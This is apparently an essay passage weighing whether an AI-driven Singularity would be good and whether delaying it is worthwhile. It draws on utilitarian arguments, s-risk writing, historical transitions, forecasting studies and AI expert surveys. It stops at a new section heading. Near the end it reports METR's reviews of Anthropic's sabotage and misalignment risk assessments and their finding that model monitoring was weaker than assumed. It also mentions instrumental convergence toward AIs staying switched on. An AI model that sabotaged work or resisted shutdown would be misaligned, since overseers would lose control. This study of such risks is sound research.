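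In reply to a critic, Barnett compared the lives a pause in AI development would save with the lives it would lose. If there is a 2% risk that AI kills everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause saves 1% of the population in expectation. Around 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die over the same ten years. If AI would have saved all of them, the pause loses about eight times as many lives as it saves. It is far too optimistic to assume that AI would prevent every death, starting immediately, but the pause would still lose more lives than it saved if AI would have prevented only a quarter of them. The critic accepted that if future lives count for nothing, a pause must cut the risk by roughly one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, and expected that it would do better than that. So on the harm to people now alive, the two disagreed mostly about how much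 a pause would reduce the risk.

Barnett and his critics disagreed more deeply about the value of AI lives. Barnett granted that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, that they would care less than humans about creating welfare, or that they would cause immense suffering, but he complained that people seldom make these arguments in detail. His critics replied that he had the burden of proof backwards, because the claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one is a bold one. Barnett answered that, if we don't know how valuable it would be, it might also be far more valuable.

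Uncertainty about consciousness lowers the expected score of AI successors but not of humans, because people know that humans are conscious and do not know whether AIs would be. If AI successors have a 50% chance of being conscious, their score on the total view drops from +100 to about +50. Moving ten percentage points of probability from AIs to humans is then worth about 5, even without any preference for one's own species. Barnett could restore the tie by showing that conscious AIs would be twice as numerous or twice as happy as humans, which is possible but would need an argument.

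Other critics thought the argument relied too heavily on the word "impartial". They said that people can judge a future only by their own values, and that the next human generation will share most of those values through genes and culture, while an AI probably will not. Barnett replied that AIs will also inherit a good deal because they learn from human writing, and that "human values" covers people who disagree profoundly with one another. He also doubted that ordinary people care much about the species. He expects most people would choose 100 years of utopia for everyone alive, followed by a painless death and sentient aliens inheriting the Earth, over two hellish years followed by a painful death and replacement by a new set of humans. They probably would, but the choice also sets a century of bliss against two years of torment, so it shows only that there is a limit to what people would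 sacrifice for the survival of the species.

Barnett is right that the total view alone doesn't justify delay. A total utilitarian case for delay also needs a premise about how good the AIs' future would be, which can come from doubts about whether AIs will be conscious or about what they will want. Giving special weight to humanity can also justify delay, and may be perfectly reasonable, but it isn't utilitarian.

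### Whether a future with humanity would be good

The table assumes that humans flourish in one outcome. If the average future in which humanity survives would be bad, then on the total view, lowering the risk of extinction would be no reason for delay.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) is the best-known case for optimism. Its first approach, extrapolating from the present, was inconclusive. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but humans are a small minority of animals. For every person there are roughly 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Many wild animals live briefly and die painfully. If a civilisation like today's spread through space and took its animals along, the overall outcome might be good or bad depending on how much an insect counts.

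Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gave a positive result when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and a negative one when they used the square root of that number. If an animal has one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human, it takes 10,000 such animals to matter as much as one person under the first rule, but only 100 under the second. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth, or whether either is any good, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that changing their other assumptions could also switch the result between positive and negative.

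They put more trust in an argument about what powerful future agents will want. They compare those agents' preferences about the world with the preferences people today would have after long reflection. The two could be parallel, with future agents valuing the same things. They could be orthogonal, with future agents caring about things people today would consider neutral, or anti-parallel, with future agents prizing what people today would find terrible. Future agents who reflect on morality will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than anyone has now, which favours parallel preferences. If their values drift at random instead, they will almost certainly end up orthogonal, because there are countless things to care about and very few are the exact opposite of what people value.

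One argument is that future agents with enormous power will sometimes use it to create good things and hardly ever use it to create bad things on purpose. Harm would come mainly as a side effect, as it does in factory farming, where people want cheap meat and are indifferent to the animals. These side effects could be enormous if future agents used vast numbers of conscious digital workers. But minds designed to be as happy as possible would feel far more happiness per unit of resources than workers designed for a job would feel suffering, so a modest amount of altruism might outweigh a great deal of indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that humanity's spread through space has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, except those that give strong priority to preventing suffering.

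They did not rely much on the hope that future people could stop a bad future, because agents wise enough to stop it would probably have made a good future anyway, and malicious or indifferent agents would carry on.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher concerned with reducing future suffering, first disputes the moral premise that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. This premise implies that a world of perfectly happy people is worse than a world where an even larger number of people live in constant torment, provided the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks it is so hard to believe that people should take seriously the view that nothing can make up for extreme suffering. If they do, the fact that most future agents mean well is little reassurance, since well-meaning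 civilisations could still contain billions of tormented minds.

His second objection should worry even people who reject the first. Many who hope for a great future also think that value is complex, requiring a mixture of things such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety, and that lacking one of them can ruin the value of the rest. Suffering is simpler, because a mind that feels only intense pain is already in a very bad state. A future close to the ideal might therefore lack most of what is good and still contain a lot that is bad. This weakens the argument from intentions, because people who aim for complex goods can fail to produce them and cause simple harms in the process.

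DiGiovanni also expects future values to favour spreading life, since cultures that discouraged it would tend to die out. He doubts that moral progress will keep up with technology. For example, an optimist in 1921 could have predicted a century of growing concern for others and still failed to foresee factory farming.

Someone this pessimistic might seem bound to welcome extinction. DiGiovanni opposes actively increasing the risk, because doing so would betray other people's values, could cause worse catastrophes and would discredit efforts to reduce suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer pessimists a different reason to want humanity to survive, which is that something worse might colonise space instead. DiGiovanni turns this into a test. Let *p* be the chance that others colonise if humans die out, and let *x* be how many times worse their colonisation would be than humanity's. If human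 colonisation does harm *D*, extinction leads to expected harm of *p* × *x* × *D*. That exceeds *D* only if

*x* > 1/*p*

If *p* is one in four, the alternative colonisers must be more than four times as bad as humans. DiGiovanni sees no strong evidence that they would be, and tentatively guesses that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, is less pessimistic. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), he weighs many arguments on each side. Declines in violence, disease and poverty suggest that humanity tends to improve things, but he also considers several ways in which suffering might count for more than happiness or be easier to produce. Overall, he estimates that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive", and he would put more effort into improving the quality of future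 lives and less into increasing their number. His estimate fits the evidence better than a confident verdict that the future will be good or bad. The case for optimism depends on how far good intentions control the side effects of technology, and history has examples of both success and failure in this.

A good average might not settle the matter either. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, even when they care about the long-run future as much as anyone. Say the future has a 70% chance of being worth +100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is +40. A cautious rule might start from the worst outcome and square the probability of doing better, which gives

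−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

An empty world, which is certain to be worth zero, then ranks slightly higher. Many readers will think this counts against the rule. It also shows that optimism about the future depends heavily on averaging.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

DiGiovanni is troubled by s-risks, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines as outcomes whose severe suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Such an outcome need not be bad on balance. The vast world from the table has nine happy minds for every one in agony, but it easily meets the definition because a tenth of a universe's population is far more than everyone who has ever lived.

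Sotala and Gloor distinguish this from a net suffering outcome, in which at some point more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. A pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history, is worse still. Classical utilitarians would try to avoid all of these outcomes. They might accept a period of net suffering if it led to a larger number of happy lives later, but they would never accept the pan-generational kind. People who think nothing can make up for torture would reject even the table's vast world, and many who believe in rights would object to forcing anyone to endure it.

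Competition or cruelty could lead a civilisation to produce a great deal of suffering even though hardly anyone wants it. Bostrom has imagined an economy of digital minds that do nothing but work, in which anxious or miserable workers might be the most productive. Employers who kept their workers happy would then go out of business. Advanced technology could also let sadists torment victims indefinitely, or let players fill games with conscious characters who exist to be hurt.

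A superintelligence could also cause suffering without malice. It might run detailed simulations of people to study them, or build huge numbers of smaller minds to carry out its plans. Pain evolved because it helps steer behaviour, so those minds might feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. Sotala and Gloor add that they might feel little pleasure. On one psychological theory, positive emotions lead creatures to explore and to build skills and friendships, and a superintelligence directing its workers centrally might not want them to do that. The risk depends on how simple a conscious mind can be. If suffering requires a rare kind of self-awareness, an AI would be much less likely to create it by accident.

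None of this makes the worst outcomes probable. Civilisations have many more reasons to create happiness than misery, and Sotala and Gloor cite the argument that even a weak benevolent bias could make the future good on balance, if some agents deliberately create the happiest minds they can. But factory farming developed even though most people disapprove of cruelty to animals, so a large s-risk is hard to dismiss as science fiction.

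People who give priority to suffering need not want the Singularity to come later. Sotala and Gloor point out that a well-designed superintelligence may also be the best protection against these outcomes, because it could restrain both competition and cruelty. Keeping humans in charge might not help much. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that space colonisation would probably multiply suffering even under human control, for example if people took wild animals to other planets. The center's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) leaves open whether a rogue AI would cause more suffering than the alternatives. For someone who shares these concerns, a delay is worth having if people use it to prevent suffering, but it may be worthless if they use it only to keep control.

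MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* that, given uncertainty between moral views, bad things like suffering should count roughly four to ten times as much as good things like happiness. In the table's vast world, a weight of four gives 90 − 40 = +50, and a weight of ten gives 90 − 100 = −10. The total becomes negative once the weight exceeds nine, which is near the top of his range.

### How far short a surviving humanity might fall

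MacAskill himself is more worried about futures that are good but could have been far better. He divides the problem into two numbers. *S* is the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, and *F* is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best future it could feasibly reach. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth about nothing, then

expected value = *S* × *F*

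He thinks that *S* is above 80% and *F* below 10%. At exactly those figures, the future is worth 8% of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points, and raising *F* to 12.5% would do as much good. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much.

This all depends on *F* being low, which would surprise most people. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on a restored Earth and beyond, with very little animal suffering. They argue that even this world could fall far short of what was possible. It might be too small, since a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them. Its people might treat digital minds as property. They might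 also misunderstand wellbeing and fill space with blissful machines when friendship and achievement were what mattered, or the reverse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many such factors. If there are ten factors and a civilisation scores 80% on each, its future is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best possible future. A civilisation that scores 100% on nine and 10% on the last gets only 10%. History gives the idea some support, since most societies have contained at least one moral catastrophe, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, that seemed normal at the time.

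A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. A great future might be likely for the same reason, if people or AIs discover what is valuable and pursue it. This also bears on Barnett's argument, because AIs that wanted something unrelated to welfare would almost certainly miss the target, and that is a reason to value their future less that doesn't depend on loyalty to our own species. But if humans would miss it too, keeping them in charge is less valuable than it first appears.

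The estimate of *F* conflicts with the gambles most people would accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by the gambles it would be right to accept, with extinction at zero. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 60% of a near-ideal future, people should give it up for a 60% chance of that future and a 40% chance of extinction, which almost nobody would do. A reader can conclude that nearly everyone undervalues the best futures, or that common-sense utopia already has most of the value of a near-ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, but argue that most plausible moral theories count only a narrow range of futures as near-ideal, and that it is surprisingly hard to construct one that doesn't. That is a good reply to someone who wants a theory, but someone who trusts their judgement about the gamble more than any theory can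 reasonably keep *F* high. With *F* at 70% and *S* still at 80%, perfecting the future would gain 24 points and securing survival 14, so the factor of 36 would shrink to less than 2.

MacAskill thinks the biggest weakness is whether anyone can do much about *F*. The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to both problems, and nobody has one for either. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), a reader raised this concern with Moorhouse, asking why, if the ideal future is a small island that people will probably miss even when they aim for it, they shouldn't improve the ship and keep it in pleasant waters. Aiming for the ideal could mean passing up a very good future that was within reach.

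MacAskill's own proposals partly address this. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best future would look like and should not commit to any vision of it. He wants to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society can still steer towards something better. That sounds a lot like improving the ship. People may still disagree about how much present comfort or safety to give up to keep future options open.

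Under this model, a delay has to be judged by its effect on both *S* and *F*. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the future is worth 8%. A delay that raised *S* to 90% would add 1 point. If the same delay also let a single regime entrench itself and lowered *F* to 8%, the future would be worth only 7.2%, even though humanity would be more likely to survive. A delay that raised *F* to 20% without changing *S* would add 8 points. One participant in the discussion wanted an immediate pause to work on how AIs reason about ethics before they start advising people on it. Another thought a pause could be about ten times as useful a couple of years later, when AI would be able to help with the work.

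## How well the valence of a transition can be forecast

MacAskill's figures for survival and for the quality of the future are guesses, as are most of the probabilities in arguments about a Singularity. Someone who wanted better estimates could study how earlier transitions turned out, how often critics of new technology were right, how accurately people have forecast distant events, and what AI experts now expect. This evidence is useful, but none of it comes close to settling whether a Singularity would be good.

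### Farming and industry

Farming began about 12,000 years ago and at first seems to have made people less healthy. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987), the geographer Jared Diamond reported that men in Greece and Turkey averaged about 175 cm towards the end of the last ice age and 160 cm by 3000 BC. People at Dickson Mounds in Illinois took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. The farmers' skeletons show almost 50% more enamel defects from malnutrition than those of the foragers before them, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Their estimated life expectancy at birth was 19 years, down from 26 for the foragers.

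Later work suggests a smaller drop in height. The first farmers in much of Europe were migrants, so part of the difference in height could be genetic. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA would predict. By that measure, early farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers. Also correcting for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance.

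Bone lesions are also hard to interpret. A lesion takes time to form, so a skeleton with one may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others before lesions could form. Farmers also had more children than foragers did, and a growing population buries many infants, which lowers the average age at death in its cemeteries even if nobody's chances of survival have worsened. Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers, but it is hard to know by how much.

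Suppose early farmers were a good deal worse off than foragers, so that a forager's life was worth 100 and a farmer's 70. One common set of estimates puts the world's population at 4 million before farming and 14 million in 3000 BC. The average life would then have become 30% worse, while total welfare rose from 400 million to 980 million. A total utilitarian in 3000 BC would have called farming a success, but someone who cared about how well the typical person lived would have called it a disaster. On a person-affecting view it hardly mattered, because the change took so many generations that the people alive at the start barely felt it.

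Today the average looks good as well. World life expectancy is about 73, compared with roughly 21 to 37 in the hunter-gatherer groups that anthropologists have studied. Most of that gain came in the last two centuries, so by this standard the transition to farming was bad for about 10,000 years.

Industrialisation took much less time to raise living standards, though historians dispute how much less. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in 1983 that British workers' wages, adjusted for prices, nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein used new figures for earnings and prices and allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

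Robert Allen calls the period when wages lagged behind output "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. Allen estimates that over the 60 years from 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose 46% but real wages rose only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%, or about 1.3% a year.

Wages also leave out disease. Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitation put the average age at death in labourers' families at 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. Manchester had many young families, which exaggerates the difference because a younger population has a lower average age at death even if it is equally healthy. But disease in crowded towns with filthy water undoubtedly killed many people.

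Even if historians agreed that industrialisation was good, they could still disagree about whether Britain should have industrialised more slowly. Better sewers would have saved many of Manchester's children, and a later transition might have benefited from germ theory. But waiting would have kept later generations poor for longer, and germ theory might have come later too.

None of these figures includes animals. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered about 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and more than 80 billion a year by the early 2020s, an increase from under three per person to about ten. Estimates of the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 range from 78 billion to 171 billion. Roughly 30 billion farmed birds and mammals are alive at any moment, or nearly four per person. If an average year of human life is worth +1, the combined total for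 people and these animals turns negative once an average year of an animal's life is worse than about −0.27. Adding 13 farmed fish per person moves the threshold to about −0.06. Readers may have to conclude that the two transitions have been bad so far if they think the lives of chickens and fish are full of pain, but they can ignore this if they think these animals hardly feel anything.

The first farmers could not have foreseen how farming would turn out. They had no writing and no earlier transition to learn from, and most of them probably never saw themselves as choosing a new way of life. Even a perfect forecast of the next 5,000 years would have misled them about the life of the average person today.

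People in industrial Britain had statistics and economists, but still disagreed about whether industrialization would turn out well. The economist David Ricardo, who had thought that machinery benefited everyone, changed his mind in 1821 and argued that it could harm workers. Engels expected a revolution in England, shortly before wages began to climb. The historian Thomas Macaulay did much better. In 1830 he imagined a Britain of 1930 with 50 million people who were better fed, clothed and housed than those of his own time, with machines in every house. The population came to about 46 million, and he was right about the rest, although he also thought everyone would travel by steam. His success is encouraging, but readers remember his forecast partly because it came true, and it didn't mention factory farming.

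### The record of technology's critics

Macaulay argued that people who could see nothing but improvement behind them had no reason to expect decline ahead. *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky grew up with a modern version of this argument. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read a book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, replying to environmentalists who had predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources and that massive famines were only years away. He believed that the same battle had recurred since the Industrial Revolution and that anyone could look up the results. In his view, scientists and engineers had raised living standards, while their opponents had resisted smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in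 childbirth.

Besides listing embarrassing predictions, Yudkowsky explains why people are too cautious. They notice when a new product hurts someone, but usually not when a delay does. His example is the drug thalidomide, which caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where regulators had not approved it. Caution appears to have worked in that case, but he cites an estimate that the American regulator's slower approvals prevent 5,000 casualties a year and cause at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying drugs that work. On those figures, slower approvals cause 4 to 24 times as many casualties as they prevent.

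The argument is strong for drugs. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, some people die, but doctors learn of the danger and stop prescribing it. The same is true of most technologies that critics have feared. A fair record would also include the critics who were right, such as the physician Alice Hamilton, who warned against leaded petrol in 1925. Even so, someone who had bet on every new technology since 1800 would have done well, at least if they counted only the effects on humans.

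A debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998 changed Yudkowsky's mind. Other enthusiasts were confident that people could easily defend themselves against it, and some spoke of impregnable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end he had noticed that the survival of intelligent life was at risk, whereas before he had acted as though only individuals could die.

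He decided that people should develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, without reconsidering the rest of his beliefs. He had already wanted to develop AI at full speed for other reasons. His example shows how easily people can treat a new risk as an argument for what they already wanted to do, whether that was to speed technology up or slow it down.

The historical record is biased because only survivors can compile it. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as a failure. Any civilisation that looks back will find that it has survived all its inventions so far, whether because they were safe or because it was lucky.

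Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Imagine that humanity has developed ten technologies that might have destroyed it, and that there are two equally likely possibilities. Either they were all perfectly safe, or each had a 5% chance of killing everyone. If they were dangerous, the chance of surviving all ten was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who treats survival as ordinary evidence should now be

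1 / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 63%

confident that they were safe. Someone who thinks that survival tells us nothing, because nobody could have observed anything else, should stay at 50%.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas defends the use of survival as evidence. John Leslie's story of a firing squad shows why this is plausible. A prisoner who survives when 50 expert marksmen fire could not have observed being dead, but would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas's side of the argument seems stronger, but the evidence is still weak. Ten lucky escapes raise confidence only from 50% to 63%, or to about 53% if the risk per technology were 1%. Few past inventions could have killed everyone, and a thousand harmless ones would be little evidence about a superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord adds that we cannot tell from history whether progress brings humanity's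 end closer.

Near misses would help more, because they leave witnesses. The Cold War had several, but historians cannot easily say how close any of them came to nuclear war, so near misses do not provide a clear figure either.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Very few people have made careful forecasts and then waited decades to score them. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants, found that most past forecasting exercises lack a baseline, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard, and that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate.

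The psychologist Philip Tetlock, best known for studying the predictions of political experts, collected long-range forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 candidates would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the forecasts once 25 years had passed.

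The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table compares specialists in each subject with well-educated non-specialists and with a formula that gave every country the average rate of change for the period. The formula had an unfair advantage because it used rates that nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

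| Question and horizon | Specialists | Non-specialists | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists did impressively well on nuclear weapons. Forecasting 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country went on to declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists. They spent about a minute on each country. This result is evidence against the view that forecasts are worthless after five years.

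On borders, expertise made no difference and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast. Extending the trend suggests that border forecasts would be no better than a coin toss after just over 50 years. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and that the samples were small. The world was also fairly calm in those years.

Of the questions the forecasters answered, the one about nuclear war is the closest to a question about a Singularity. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody will ever know whether the true yearly risk was 5% or a billion times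 smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is about 28%, so doing so would not be very surprising. Forecasters' record on a hundred border disputes can therefore show a great deal about their skill, but the outcome of an event that happens only once shows almost nothing about their skill at forecasting it.

No one in these studies forecast whether a change would be good, either. That requires predicting how the world would differ with and without the change, not just what the world will be like. The economist David Rhys Bernard came closer to testing this by asking 511 people to predict the results of seven randomised trials that had followed their participants for at least five years. Such trials estimate a treatment's effect by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. Across 25,980 forecasts, experienced forecasters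 and academics both did better than members of the public. The forecasters were no better than the academics at naming the most likely result, but they gave more realistic ranges around it. All the groups were overconfident.

*Forecasting Social Science* provides shorter-range evidence for the same conclusion. It covers 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, people overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. People who predict that a technology will transform everything may likewise be overestimating the size of its effects but be right about their direction.

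Bernard and Eva Vivalt consider much longer horizons in their chapter *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?* in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they argue that incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics make it very hard to forecast events decades or centuries ahead. In a nonlinear system, a small difference now can become a huge one later, so better measurement improves long-range forecasts only a little.

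A forecast can be unreliable and still be worth something. Suppose that someone starts with no idea whether a transition will be good or bad, so that their estimate is zero with a wide spread around it, and then hears a forecast of its valence. If *σ*² is the variance of their initial estimate and *ε*² the variance of the forecast's error, the best estimate is

forecast × *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ε*²)

When the error variance equals the prior variance, a forecast of +100 justifies an estimate of +50. When the error variance is nine times as large, it justifies only +10. Bernard used statistical forecasts of trial results to estimate how fast the error grows with time, and found that it grew gradually. If that continues, distant consequences should still carry some weight. But trials that last a few years or decades are weak evidence about how error grows over a million years.

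The formula shrinks estimates of distant effects towards zero and leaves near ones almost unchanged. It never turns a forecast of a good outcome into a forecast of a bad one, but it can change whether delay is worthwhile. Suppose waiting a year is certain to do 20 units of harm through lives lost soon, and a noisy forecast puts the long-run benefit at +1,000. If the error variance is 99 times the initial variance, the benefit shrinks to +10 and waiting is no longer worthwhile. If it is only nine times as large, the benefit shrinks to +100 and waiting is still right. The argument over delay therefore depends partly on how noisy long-range forecasts are, and these studies are too small to settle that.

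Some long-range forecasting is fairly easy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports that simple statistical models gave reasonably accurate ranges for several economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. Such models assume that the future will vary about as much as the past did. A Singularity would break that assumption, as farming and industry did.

### What AI experts expect

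Some near-term forecasts about AI have been accurate. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed survey forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do all human work would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their accuracy on the tests is a reason to take their views on the pace of progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of extinction, because predicting a test score does not require knowing what a superintelligence would want.

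The newest large panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), was asked how the size of AI's impact on human society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. When the institute first asked this question in 2025, the median expert expected an impact on the scale of electricity or the car. These answers don't show whether the panellists expect the impact to be good or bad, since an enormous impact could be a golden age or a catastrophe.

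For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. 56% expected a positive effect and 15% a negative one, while among the general public 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. The experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on it. The question also covered only 20 years, and a person could consistently expect AI to be good for that long and disastrous afterwards.

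Other surveys cover only the worst outcomes, and their results vary widely. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their average answer was 16.2% and their median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of this question, and that their average before the event was 50.5%. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk and the organisers had added a phrase about AI developing unimpeded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast that human-level AI will be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run" stands at 59.6%, based on only 29 participants.

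The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of whom to ask. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, changing the form of the question shifted the public's estimates of extinction risk by several orders of magnitude. People with a settled belief about the risk would not answer so differently, so most respondents were probably making up a number on the spot, and some experts may be too.

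In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) paid specialists and superforecasters to try to persuade each other over four months in 2022, but neither group moved the other much. At the end, the typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Some near-term questions have since been resolved, and both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The specialists were less wrong, which slightly favours their view, but a correct forecast that AI would win a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad wouldn't show whether AI will cause extinction.

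Lack of knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as power and staying switched on. The least worried experts tended to know least about these ideas. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so this pattern doesn't show that learning about the danger makes people see it.

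Even a perfect survey would leave the valence open. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI. Their average answers were 24% for extremely good, 28% for good on balance, 17% for neutral, 13% for bad on balance and 18% for extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. The views are old, but the form of the question is better than that of most later surveys. With scores of +100, +50, 0, −50 and −100, the expected valence is

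24 + 14 + 0 − 6.5 − 18 = +13.5

If an existential catastrophe scores below −175 instead, the result is negative.

In the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. For many respondents, a modest change in how they scored the extremes could reverse their overall verdict.

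### Assessing the danger from today's models

It should be easier to judge the danger from an AI system that already exists than from a superintelligence that nobody has built. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and has let METR examine some of these reports. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was "very low but not negligible". The following May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument about the danger of AI automating research and development.

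In its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence might still support the older rating. METR assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models could not do very much, rather than because of their alignment training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

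These were favourable conditions for a forecast. The assessors could study real models, they saw material the public did not, and they had to consider only one kind of harm over a short period. They still reached little more than a best guess. Estimating the expected valence of a Singularity requires predicting the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist, and then judging the world they would create.

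Ruling out a danger is a much stricter test than estimating its probability. METR did make a best guess, which may be enough for a decision about timing. But METR based that guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and a Singularity would remove those limits.

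## What to do when nobody knows whether the outcome will be good

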